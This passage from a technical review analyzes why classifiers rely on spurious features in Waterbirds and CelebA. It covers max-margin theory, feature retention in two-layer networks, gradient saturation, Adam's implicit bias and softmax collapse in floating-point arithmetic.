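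The CelebA models were ResNet-10s with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on up to 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The best worst-group results came from models too small to fit the training data.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
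| CelebA | Large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fitted every training example in those groups.

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analyze a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and many pure noise inputs. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so a weight along one example's noise vector raises that example's margin and has almost no effect on other predictions. They call fitting an example this way memorization, and each memorized example adds to the squared norm of the weights.

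A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorize the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. A classifier that uses a noisy core feature must memorize the examples for which that feature is misleading or too weak, which make up a constant fraction of the training set. Max-margin training selects the classifier with the smaller norm. Suppose the core feature misclassifies 16% of examples, as it does when its noise is as large as its signal. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, the core-feature classifier would have to memorize about 760 images, compared with 240 for a classifier based on the background. The comparison is rough, because some examples can add more to the norm than others, but it suggests that the background loses its advantage once the core feature's error rate falls to around the minority share.

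Their theorem applies only when the majority share is at least 0.9995, the core feature is at least as noisy as in the example above, and the spurious feature has almost no noise. With enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a comparable setting with unlimited data and equally weighted groups, a model with no noise inputs can keep this error below one quarter. Waterbirds has a majority share of 0.95, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates there.

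Memorization also weakens the correction of the spurious weight during training. In this linear model, a gradient step on the minority examples lowers the shared weight b and raises each example's own noise weight. Both changes increase the example's margin. If the minority examples all have the same margin, the increase from lowering b is proportional to the number of minority examples, and the increase from memorization is proportional to the squared length of a noise vector. With 240 minority examples and a squared length of 2,400, memorization would add ten times as much to each margin as the fall in b, so the minority examples would saturate after only a small correction to b.

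Minority examples can saturate at different times. In a related model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that margin growth always slows for majority examples but can speed up or slow down for a minority example, depending on how strongly that example expresses the spurious and core features.

### Larger models that did no harm

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models did no worse on the worst group when trained with plain ERM, without reweighting. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size made little difference. Networks trained from random starting weights got neither better nor worse with size on either dataset.

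These results conflict less with those of Sagawa and colleagues than they seem to. Sagawa and colleagues also found that plain ERM does badly on the worst group at every model size. In their experiments, reweighting helped the small models, and the larger models lost that benefit. The models Pham and colleagues trained never had it. The ERM worst-group accuracies they list for comparison with another method are only 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA.

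The improvement from larger pretrained models is still evidence against a simple rule that more parameters mean more reliance on the background. A plausible explanation is that a larger pretrained network has cleaner bird features, so it needs to memorize fewer images. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, which fits this explanation, although the experiments did not test it. The ResNets were also trained for only 100 epochs and with weight decay, so their final accuracies are weak evidence about the max-margin limit.

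### When the limit ignores the spurious feature

The max-margin solution can be good or bad for the minority, depending on the hardest examples in each group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for linear classifiers. In their model the four groups have the same symmetric distribution around different centers. The label shifts the center along the core direction, and the background shifts it along the spurious direction by a distance d either way.

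The result depends on how much farther the most extreme example of a large group lies from its center than the most extreme example of a small group:

- If this difference becomes negligible compared with 2d as the groups grow, the two-dimensional max-margin classifier converges to the core-only one, which has the best possible worst-group accuracy. Uniform distributions satisfy the condition, since they have a hard edge that both groups soon reach.
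- If the difference stays above 2d by a small allowance for chance, the classifier converges to the one that would be ideal if the minority did not exist. Gaussian distributions can satisfy this condition, because their extremes keep moving outward as the sample grows.

Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that Nagarajan and colleagues did not say which distributions make their lower bound positive. One answer is distributions with long tails, where a large group contains hard examples that a small group lacks.

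The condition for the fully spurious limit is hard to meet, however. For Gaussian groups the size of the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds (3,498 and 56 images), the extremes differ by roughly 1.2 standard deviations. The centers of the land and water groups would have to be closer together than that, which would make the background a weak cue. With a stronger cue, the theorem does not rule out an intermediate limit that uses the background to some extent.

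They also tested real features by applying *last-layer retraining* to a ResNet-50 trained on each dataset. This method keeps the network's features and fits a new final linear layer, here on a subsample with equally sized groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they kept only the four main directions of variation in the features, so the gains don't depend on having thousands of dimensions in which to memorize. Histograms of the main Waterbirds feature did not look uniform, which is only weak evidence for the long-tail account.

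### Recovery followed by decline

When a linear classifier is trained without weight decay, its relative spurious weight must eventually move toward its value in the max-margin solution. Worst-group accuracy should then recover if the weight started above that value and decline if it started below. Recovery is likely when the minority contains birds as hard as the hardest in the majority, or when the core features are clean enough that little needs memorizing. Decline is likely when nearly all the hard birds are in the majority, or when a core feature is so noisy that memorizing the minority takes a smaller weight norm than relying on that feature.

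The path need not go in one direction. Suppose that in the earlier numerical case with p = 0.95, one majority bird in a thousand has clarity 0.1 and every other training bird has clarity 1. Training proceeds as in the four-point example. For the last column, the clarity of minority test birds is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.

| Time t | Core weight a | Spurious weight b | b/a | Minority test accuracy |
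|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 7,000 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 0.37 | 70% |
| Limit | – | – | 0.45 | 61% |

The model classifies every training example correctly throughout. At first the hard birds are too few to matter, and the relative weight falls as it did in the four-point example. But the core weight raises their margins only a tenth as fast as the others', so their gradients fade more slowly. By about t = 7,000 they supply enough of the remaining gradient to make the relative weight rise again. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, the hard birds would make up about five images.

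At a learning rate of 0.1, b/a reaches its low point after 70,000 steps, and the fall to 77% accuracy takes 10 million. More hard birds would make the reversal earlier but smaller. If one bird in twenty is hard, b/a never drops much below 0.4, so it has little room to rise. In this two-weight model, a large decline in accuracy therefore takes far longer than an ordinary training run. A sharp fall in worst-group accuracy within a few hundred epochs would more likely come from memorization or from changes in the network's features.

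## Two-layer networks: is the spurious feature forgotten once the core feature is learned?

Training a linear classifier changes only the weights on fixed inputs. A neural network also learns its features during training, and further training could remove them. For example, once a network can recognize birds, its water and forest neurons might turn into additional bird neurons. The network would then have *forgotten* the background in a stronger sense than if the background's relative weight had only fallen, because it would no longer represent the background at all.

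In experiments with artificial data, small networks forget little of the spurious feature after learning the core feature if the majority share is high. This is partly because gradients vanish, but also because the majority and minority gradients on the spurious feature cancel, as in the linear model.

### Parities and staircases

Qiu and colleagues used inputs made up of +1s and −1s. One set of coordinates determines the core feature, a separate set determines the spurious feature, and the rest are random. They built both features from two kinds of function:

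- A *parity* of degree d is the product of d coordinates. Any smaller subset of these coordinates carries no information about the product.
- A *staircase* of degree d is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, continued up to the product of d coordinates. The short products are easy to learn and help with the longer ones.

The spurious and core features had degrees 4 and 10 in the main parity experiment, and 7 and 14 in the staircase experiment. The majority share was 0.9 in both. The two-layer network had 100 hidden neurons and was trained with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. Each batch of 64 examples was newly generated, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize. The closest equivalent to zero training error is the point from which the network classifies new examples from both groups correctly.

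To test for forgetting, Qiu and colleagues regularly paused training and fitted a new last layer to predict the spurious feature from the hidden neurons. If this new layer predicts accurately, the hidden neurons still represent the feature, whether or not the network's own output uses it. The team also tracked the weights.

With p = 0.9, the spurious feature stayed easy to decode long after the network had learned the core feature, and the weights on it stayed high in both layers. Adding a penalty on large weights did not change this. With p around 0.6, both decoding accuracy and the weights declined as the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues conclude that networks generally retain spurious features, and that the strength of the correlation determines how well they retain them.

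The network still learned to classify correctly while retaining the spurious feature, and eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even with p = 0.99. As in the four-point example, a retained spurious feature causes no errors once the core contribution is larger. In one trained parity network, the last-layer weights averaged 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for spurious neurons. On photographs, a spurious feature retained at that relative strength could still cause errors because some birds are hard to see.

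### The best spurious margin for a given core margin

To explain the retention, Qiu and colleagues analyze a simplified network in which some neurons compute only the core feature and the others only the spurious feature. The core neurons add the same amount a to every example's margin. The spurious neurons add b to the margin of a majority example and subtract b from that of a minority example. This is the four-point example again, with the logistic loss and with a and b as the outputs of two groups of neurons. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

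L = p log(1 + exp(−(a + b))) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

For a fixed core margin a, the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to b is zero:

p/(1 + exp(a + b)) = (1 − p)/(1 + exp(a − b))

The left side is the majority's total upward push on b, and the right side is the minority's total downward push. At b = 0 the two denominators are equal, so the majority's push is larger whenever p is above 0.5. The best spurious margin is therefore positive at every finite core margin.

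Before the network has learned anything about the core feature, a is zero and the best b is ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 for p = 0.9. With that b, the network assigns 90% probability to the label indicated by the spurious feature, which matches how often that label is correct.

Qiu and colleagues then state that the best b goes to zero as the core margin grows without limit. They attribute retention to the fact that real training stops before this happens. The equation above gives a different limit. When a is large, the 1s in the denominators are negligible and exp(a) cancels from both sides. This leaves exp(2b) = p/(1 − p), so

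b → ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the value b* from the linear model. The best spurious margin falls to half its starting value and stays there, while the ratio b/a goes to zero.

| Core margin a | Best b, p = 0.6 | Best b, p = 0.9 | b/a, p = 0.9 | Push from each group, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | – | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.033 |
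| 5 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.000014 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.00000009 |

The loss goes to zero as a grows for any fixed b, so in that limit b = 0 is as good as any other value, which may be where the statement comes from. The correction changes the explanation of retention, because more training would not remove the spurious margin. A positive margin is optimal at every stage, and nearly all of the possible reduction has happened by a core margin of 5.

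The corrected model does not fully explain why the feature fades at p = 0.6. It predicts that b halves at both majority shares, and a newly fitted last layer could compensate for a weaker signal with larger weights. The absolute size of the margin may matter, though. At 0.20, it is less than a fifth of the margin at p = 0.9, so random fluctuations in training could more easily disrupt the few weights that produce it. The experiments do not test this guess.

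By the same calculation, the spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. When a is zero and b is at its best value, the gradient on the core neurons is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the spurious correlation, or 0.36 times for p = 0.9. As a grows, with b kept at its best value for each a, the factor rises to 2√(p(1 − p)), or 0.6, so the slowdown eases but does not disappear.

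### Why spurious neurons do not switch to the core feature

The two-margin model assumes separate core and spurious neurons, and Qiu and colleagues observed this separation in their networks. The neurons that learned the spurious feature early kept their large weights on it. Other neurons, which had not learned the spurious feature early, later learned the core feature.

They give a partial explanation for parities. A hidden neuron in these networks is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. In a spurious neuron, the weights on the spurious coordinates can be so large that the core coordinates no longer affect whether the neuron is active. The average gradient on each core weight is then exactly zero, because a core coordinate is informative only in combination with the others. This holds however large the loss is, so the explanation does not depend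 on loss saturation.

The division also appeared in image networks. For a network trained on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the bird type and another to predict the background. The two layers predicted their targets about equally well. The first relied on 135 neurons and the second on 72, with only 6 in common. On CelebA the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. These results are weaker evidence of retention than the Boolean results, because Waterbirds networks normally start from weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs and may already represent forests and lakes before training on Waterbirds.

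The learning rate may also affect how stable the division is. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) questions the assumption of a stable spurious subnetwork. One of its experiments trained a fully connected network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label. At a learning rate of 0.1, a neuron's use of the spurious feature would build up and then drop abruptly after a large gradient update. The paper suggests that misclassified minority examples caused these updates. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 on their Boolean data, so their networks were unlikely to show such resets. These resets also require examples with large losses, which become rare once the network classifies the minority correctly.

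### A linear shortcut next to XOR

Qiu and colleagues assume the division of neurons into two groups rather than deriving it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a two-layer ReLU network from its random starting weights, training both layers at once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of updating weights from small batches. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two coordinates, so the label is positive when they differ. A third coordinate, the shortcut, agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise. Every batch contains new examples, as in the parity experiments.

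Training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but they start much smaller because the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d for inputs with d coordinates. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the shortcut.

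The third phase takes up most of the run. Let w be a neuron's shortcut weight, η the learning rate and s the average margin that the shortcut gives a majority example. In each step, w changes by approximately

η w (p − 1/(1 + exp(−s)))

The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−s)) is the probability that the network assigns to the label indicated by the shortcut. The weight w grows while this probability is below p and would shrink if it were above p. Before the network learns the core feature, the shortcut therefore settles where the probability equals p, at s = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the same value as the best spurious margin from the two-margin model at a = 0.

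LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers an extreme case, where the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates d grows. With suitable settings and a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. A comparable run without the shortcut would be long enough to learn XOR. The failure on the minority is due to gradient starvation, since the majority gradients are small and there are too few minority examples to make up for them.

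The theorem does not directly cover forgetting. The run ends while the network still misclassifies the minority, so the freezing argument does not yet apply. The shortcut is also still growing, because the condition on the minority share keeps it below its balance point throughout the run.

LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a constant minority share, 100 coordinates and 10 neurons. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the XOR weights could overtake the shortcut weights. The shortcut weights rose, then fell, but did not disappear. Neurons with large XOR weights had small shortcut weights and vice versa, as in the parity networks. In similar runs, networks with 50 neurons classified both groups perfectly when the minority share was large enough.

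LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the shortcut weights fell because they had overshot the balance point. Their simplified equations make this doubtful, since with no XOR signal the shortcut weight approaches its balance point without crossing it. A more likely cause is the growth of the XOR feature, which lowers the balance point. They note in an appendix that a growing signal has this effect.

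### How long the core feature takes to catch up

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for when XOR overtakes the shortcut. They simplify the network to one representative neuron that carries both features, and assume that its output weight is always as large as its shortcut weight. The shortcut's margin is then the square of this weight, so at the balance point s* = ln(p/(1 − p)) the weight is √s*. A small XOR weight w₀ grows exponentially at the rate

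R = 2p(1 − p)s*

and reaches the size of the shortcut weight after

τ = ln(√s*/w₀)/R

One unit of τ corresponds to 1/η steps. With w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these crossing times:

| Minority share 1 − p | Shortcut margin s* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18.4 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 | 1,200 |
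| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,100 |

Cutting the minority share from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the wait almost five times as long, mainly because fewer examples strengthen the XOR feature. The initial XOR weight matters less, since starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.01 roughly doubles both times, to 24 and 110 units. These times assume that the shortcut has already reached its balance point, so a run that starts from small random weights takes somewhat longer.

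In this one-neuron model, the network begins to classify minority examples correctly at the crossing, so the formula gives the time it takes to reach zero error. The question of forgetting arises only after that. Setting the shortcut's growth to zero at that stage gives the same equation as in the two-margin model. When p = 0.9, the balance point for the shortcut margin falls from 2.20 toward 1.10 as the XOR margin grows, so the shortcut loses up to half its margin.

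The formula is less reliable when the correlation is weak. For a minority share of 0.4 it gives a crossing time of 21 units, longer than for 0.1, although a weaker shortcut should make XOR easier to learn. This happens because the formula assumes that the output weight is tied to the shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut leaves the neuron with a small output weight, which slows the growth of XOR. The simulated networks avoid this problem by learning the two features in different neurons. The crossing times are useful for showing how strongly the delay depends on the minority share when that share is small, but not for predicting the delay in a particular network.

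### Canceling gradients and vanishing gradients

According to the freezing argument, the spurious weight stays constant because the gradients vanish. In these networks, the weight can stop changing long before that. When p = 0.9 and the shortcut has reached its balance but the core feature has barely begun to grow, the average logistic loss is about 0.33. Each minority example has a gradient factor of 0.9, and each majority example has a factor of 0.1. Multiplying each factor by its group's share of the data gives a push of 0.09 from both groups. These pushes are in opposite directions and cancel, so the spurious weight stays constant even though neither push is small.

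By the time the core margin reaches 10, each push on the spurious weight has dropped to 0.000014, so the weight would hardly move even if it were far from its balance point.

Switching to equally sized groups during training is one way to tell the two situations apart. The spurious weight would start to fall immediately if the gradients had canceled, but would fall very slowly if they had vanished, as in the saturated linear classifier. Qiu and colleagues report a related experiment in which refitting only the last layer of the parity network on balanced data reduced the average weight of the spurious neurons from 0.97 to 0.01.

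When every batch contains new examples, the network cannot memorize the minority examples, so they keep pushing the spurious weight down until the core feature itself gives them a large margin. With a fixed training set, memorization can end this correction early.

Runs on limited data suggest that this difference matters. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, the network learned the core feature poorly in many runs. The retention results from unlimited data therefore show what happens when the network learns the core feature, but not whether an image network trained for hundreds of epochs on 4,795 Waterbirds photographs learns it.

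### Forgetting under squared loss

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024), a study of linear classifiers, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about forgetting, describing the effect of spurious correlations as transient. Its data form two Gaussian clusters on opposite sides of the origin. The direction from one cluster to the other is the spurious feature, and a different direction determines the label. In the main example, classifying points by cluster alone is correct 90% of the time. The classifier trains on new examples throughout, but with squared loss instead of cross-entropy.

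The classifier's weight vector first aligns almost perfectly with the spurious direction, then turns until it is nearly aligned with the core direction. The spurious direction comes first because the clusters are far apart compared with their width. With the published settings, the two stages have time constants of about 0.12 and 20, where time is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions.

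Jain and colleagues measure alignment by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the weight vector and not its length, so it behaves like a relative weight. Their exact solution also gives the absolute overlap between the weights and the spurious direction. This overlap rises from zero to a fixed value and stays there. With their settings, that value is about 0.80, while the cosine similarity falls from nearly 1 to about 0.17. The spurious feature keeps its full absolute strength as the core component grows past it. The networks trained with cross-entropy show much the same pattern, except that their spurious margin partly falls.

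Most of the apparent disagreement thus comes from the choice of measure. The choice of loss matters too, as the four-point example shows. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the margin and 1. Starting from zero, the spurious weight is then

b = ½[exp(−2(1 − p)t) − exp(−2pt)]

With squared loss and p = 0.95, b peaks at 0.40 around t = 1.6, then falls to 0.18 at t = 10 and 0.003 at t = 50. With exponential loss, b is 1.39 at t = 50 and still rising toward 1.47. Squared loss removes the spurious weight completely because its target is a finite margin of 1. Both groups can reach that margin only if b is zero, and a majority example whose margin exceeds 1 pushes b back down. Under cross-entropy, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so majority examples never push b down.

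In the model of Jain and colleagues, the spurious component remains under squared loss because the core input varies from example to example. A linear score cannot equal +1 or −1 at every point, so information about the cluster still improves the fit. The overlap of 0.80 closely matches the average label in a cluster where 90% of the points have one label and 10% the other. Squared loss explains why the relative weight settles exponentially fast instead of at the 1/ln t rate, but it guarantees complete forgetting only when the core feature can fit every label exactly.

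Jain and colleagues also ran experiments with cross-entropy. On CelebA, they trained a new last layer on a pretrained ResNet-18, using various pairs of attributes as the label and the group. For some pairs, the group with the higher test accuracy changed during training, but for several others it did not. They recorded accuracy but not the weights, so these runs do not show whether any spurious weight shrank.

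## How much gradient is left in real training runs

The freezing argument holds only if the gradients have vanished, not just canceled each other out. Published training losses give a first estimate of how small the gradients become on Waterbirds and CelebA. The size of an update also depends on the optimizer and, in extreme cases, on numerical rounding.

### From average loss to gradient

LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping, and they trained on CelebA for about three times the usual number of steps. Their ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional network with about 88 million parameters, finished with an average training loss of roughly 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA.

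Under the logistic loss, an example's gradient factor equals 1 − exp(−loss), which is close to the loss itself when the loss is small. An image with the average loss therefore has a gradient factor of about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA, compared with 0.5 at a margin of zero. Plain gradient descent makes little progress with gradients this small. In the four-point example, the average loss reaches 0.0001 at t = 10,000, and doubling the training time lowers b/a only from 0.18 to 0.16.

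But most images may have a loss different from the average. The minority groups are so small that they could account for much of the total loss without raising the average. The table shows the loss on a minority image that the reported averages would imply under different assumptions.

| Dataset | Assumed distribution of the loss | Loss per minority image | Margin | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
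| Waterbirds | Equal for all images | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| Waterbirds | Half on the 240 minority images | 0.0010 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| Waterbirds | All on the 56 waterbirds on land | 0.0086 | 4.8 | 0.0085 |
| CelebA | Equal for all images | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| CelebA | Half on the 1,387 blond men | 0.059 | 2.8 | 0.057 |
| CelebA | All on the 1,387 blond men | 0.117 | 2.1 | 0.11 |

In the four-point example, the majority and minority each account for half of the total gradient factor once the spurious weight has settled. If the same split held on CelebA, an image of a blond man could have a gradient factor more than 50 times the average, so its loss would hardly be saturated.

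The averages also differ in how many errors they allow. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.693. The total loss on Waterbirds is about 0.48, which is too low to include even one error. The total on CelebA is about 163, enough for more than 200 errors. LaBonte and colleagues also note that not all of their CelebA runs reached 100% training accuracy, so some CelebA networks may never enter the stage that the freezing argument describes.

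Data augmentation is another source of gradient. These runs randomly flip and crop the training images, so the network keeps training on new versions of the same birds. A crop that removes part of a bird can have a much smaller margin than the full image.

### Features and last layers after extra training

Very long training runs can lead to *neural collapse*, in which all training images of a class end up with nearly the same features. If this happened on Waterbirds, the last layer would receive the same features for waterbirds on land and on water, and no change to that layer could separate them.

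Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) looked for this collapse in ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured how much the features vary within each class, relative to the distance between the class averages. This ratio fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. At the end of training, it was within a factor of ten of the ratio for held-out images. Results were similar for Swin-Tiny, a transformer of comparable size.

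This is good evidence against complete collapse, but weaker evidence about what the last layer receives. Hill and colleagues measured 100,352 feature values per image, which matches a ResNet-50's 2,048 channels at 49 image positions. The last layer uses only each channel's average over those positions. Some of the measured variation may therefore come from where the bird is in the picture, and averaging largely removes that variation.

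They also tested how quickly last-layer retraining approaches the max-margin solution, using held-out images and plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. After ten times the standard number of steps, the new layer's weights still pointed far from the max-margin direction.

The low learning rate explains part of this. The held-out set for Waterbirds has about 960 images. With batches of 32, ten times the standard run is about 30,000 steps, or 30 units of t. In the four-point example, b/a is still 0.49 at t = 30. The comparison is rough because a last layer with 2,048 inputs can move faster than a classifier with two, but it suggests that such a run provides little evidence about the max-margin limit.

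Margin size did not predict accuracy well either. Hill and colleagues compared each group's smallest margin on the held-out set with its test accuracy. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 for the four Waterbirds groups and 0.46 to 0.53 for the CelebA groups. They excluded misclassified images when finding the smallest margin, which may weaken the correlation, and they used only three random seeds. Still, the results don't support inferring a group's test accuracy from how saturated its hardest correctly classified example is.

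### Why a small gradient can still produce a normal step

In plain gradient descent, a gradient that is a thousand times smaller produces a step that is a thousand times smaller. The ResNet-50s and the ConvNeXt models above were trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, for which this is not true. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. Its step is

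learning rate × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. If all gradients become a thousand times smaller and stay that small, the numerator and the square root shrink by the same factor, so the step hardly changes until the gradients approach ε in size.

Adam reduces b much faster than gradient descent does in the saturated classifier from the linear model, which had a = 10 and b = 5. If the learning rate is low enough for Adam's averages to keep up with the gradient, each weight moves by about one learning rate per step, so a rises and b falls at the same constant speed. After 3 units of t, a is 13 and b is 2. Gradient descent needed about 916,000 units to reach the same b. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam would take about 30,000 steps, and the gradient on b would still be about 50 times ε at the end.

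Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam is faster in this sense for linear classifiers, with ε set to zero and the full training set used in every step. Adam approaches a different max-margin solution from gradient descent, because the relevant norm is the largest absolute weight (the *max-norm*) instead of the Euclidean length. The rate depends on how the learning rate decays with the number of steps n. Up to constant factors, the gap to the best possible margin is at most:

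| Learning rate proportional to | Gap after n steps |
|---|---|
| n^(−k), with k below 2/3 | n^(−k/2) |
| n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) log n |
| n^(−k), with k between 2/3 and 1 | n^(−(1−k)) |
| 1/n | 1/log n |

Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of log log n/log n for gradient descent. In their simulations with 50 random data points, Adam approached the max-norm solution within a million steps, both with ε = 0 and with the default ε.

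Faster convergence does not guarantee less reliance on the background, because the max-norm solution can also use the background. In the earlier example with a few hard majority birds, both norms give the same limit, b/a = 0.45. With gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, minority accuracy took 10 million steps to recover and then fall back to 77%. Under the same assumptions as above, Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 would reach that point in about 140,000 steps, so it can speed up the decline as well as the recovery.

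With a positive ε, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the learning rate falls like 1/√n, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))², which is only about 340 for the default ε. But the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution at that point, and moving it a fixed fraction of the way toward the Euclidean one takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. In their experiments with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. They point out that the later change can improve or worsen generalization, even though the classifier already gets every training example right.

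It is less clear how far these results apply to Waterbirds. With an average gradient factor of 0.0001, the gradient on a weight falls below Adam's default ε only if changing that weight by one unit changes the margin by less than about 0.0001. Adam therefore probably still compensates for small gradients on many weights. But the theory assumes that every step uses the full training set. With batches of 32, about two thirds contain no waterbird on land. When one does appear, its large gradient raises the average squared gradient and makes the following steps smaller.

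Batch size can change the solution that Adam approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin solution. For nonlinear networks, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam learns more varied features than SGD and generalizes better on datasets with spurious correlations. That advantage may arise early in training, so it is not evidence that Adam removes a spurious feature after the loss saturates.

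The learning-rate schedule can also stop a network from changing. On Waterbirds, LaBonte et al. and Hill et al. both started at a learning rate of 0.00001 and lowered it over 100 epochs with a cosine schedule. If the schedule ends at zero, the last 25 epochs account for only 2.5% of the learning rate summed over training. A flat accuracy curve in those epochs would therefore be weak evidence of saturation.

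### When the gradient rounds to zero

The gradient of the logistic loss is never exactly zero, but the gradient a computer calculates can be. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this *softmax collapse*. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities. For two classes, the probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. When m is large enough, the computer rounds 1 + exp(−m) to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient on the correct class's score.

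The margin at which this happens depends on the number format. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the values for bfloat16, float32 and float64, and the same calculation gives the value for float16.

| Number format | Bits of precision | Margin at which the loss rounds to zero | True loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
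| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 0.0005 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 0.0000000000000001 |

Softmax collapse removes only part of the gradient. The gradient on the wrong class's score does not round to zero, because computing it does not require adding a tiny number to 1. In float32 it stays nonzero until the margin reaches about 88.

Prieto and colleagues studied how softmax collapse affects *grokking*, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%. They trained small networks without weight decay to add numbers modulo 113. For some training-set sizes, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when softmax collapse set in. This happened earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16. To check the cause, they set the correct class's gradient to zero, which stopped the improvement in much the same way. When they replaced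 the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks learned to generalize without weight decay.

These experiments are the clearest case of literal freezing, because the networks were still improving when rounding removed part of the gradient. But the tasks were modular arithmetic, a parity problem and 200 handwritten digits. Neither Prieto and colleagues nor Barron and colleagues tested Waterbirds or CelebA, and Barron and colleagues say such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. An average loss of 0.0001 corresponds to a margin of 9.2, well below the float32 threshold of 16.6, although some majority images could be above it. If the loss were computed in bfloat16, a typical Waterbirds image would already be past that format's threshold.

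Rounding would affect the majority examples first, because their margins are larger. In the two-weight model, this would weaken the majority's upward push on the spurious weight while the minority still pushed it down, so rounding could help reduce that weight, at least for a time.

Prieto and colleagues also found that much of the gradient left after zero training error scales up the existing weights, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and this scaling direction reached 0.9. An update with such a high similarity can still change the relative sizes of the weights. In the four-point example with b/a = 0.25, an update that increases only the core weight has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the weight vector, yet it lowers b/a.

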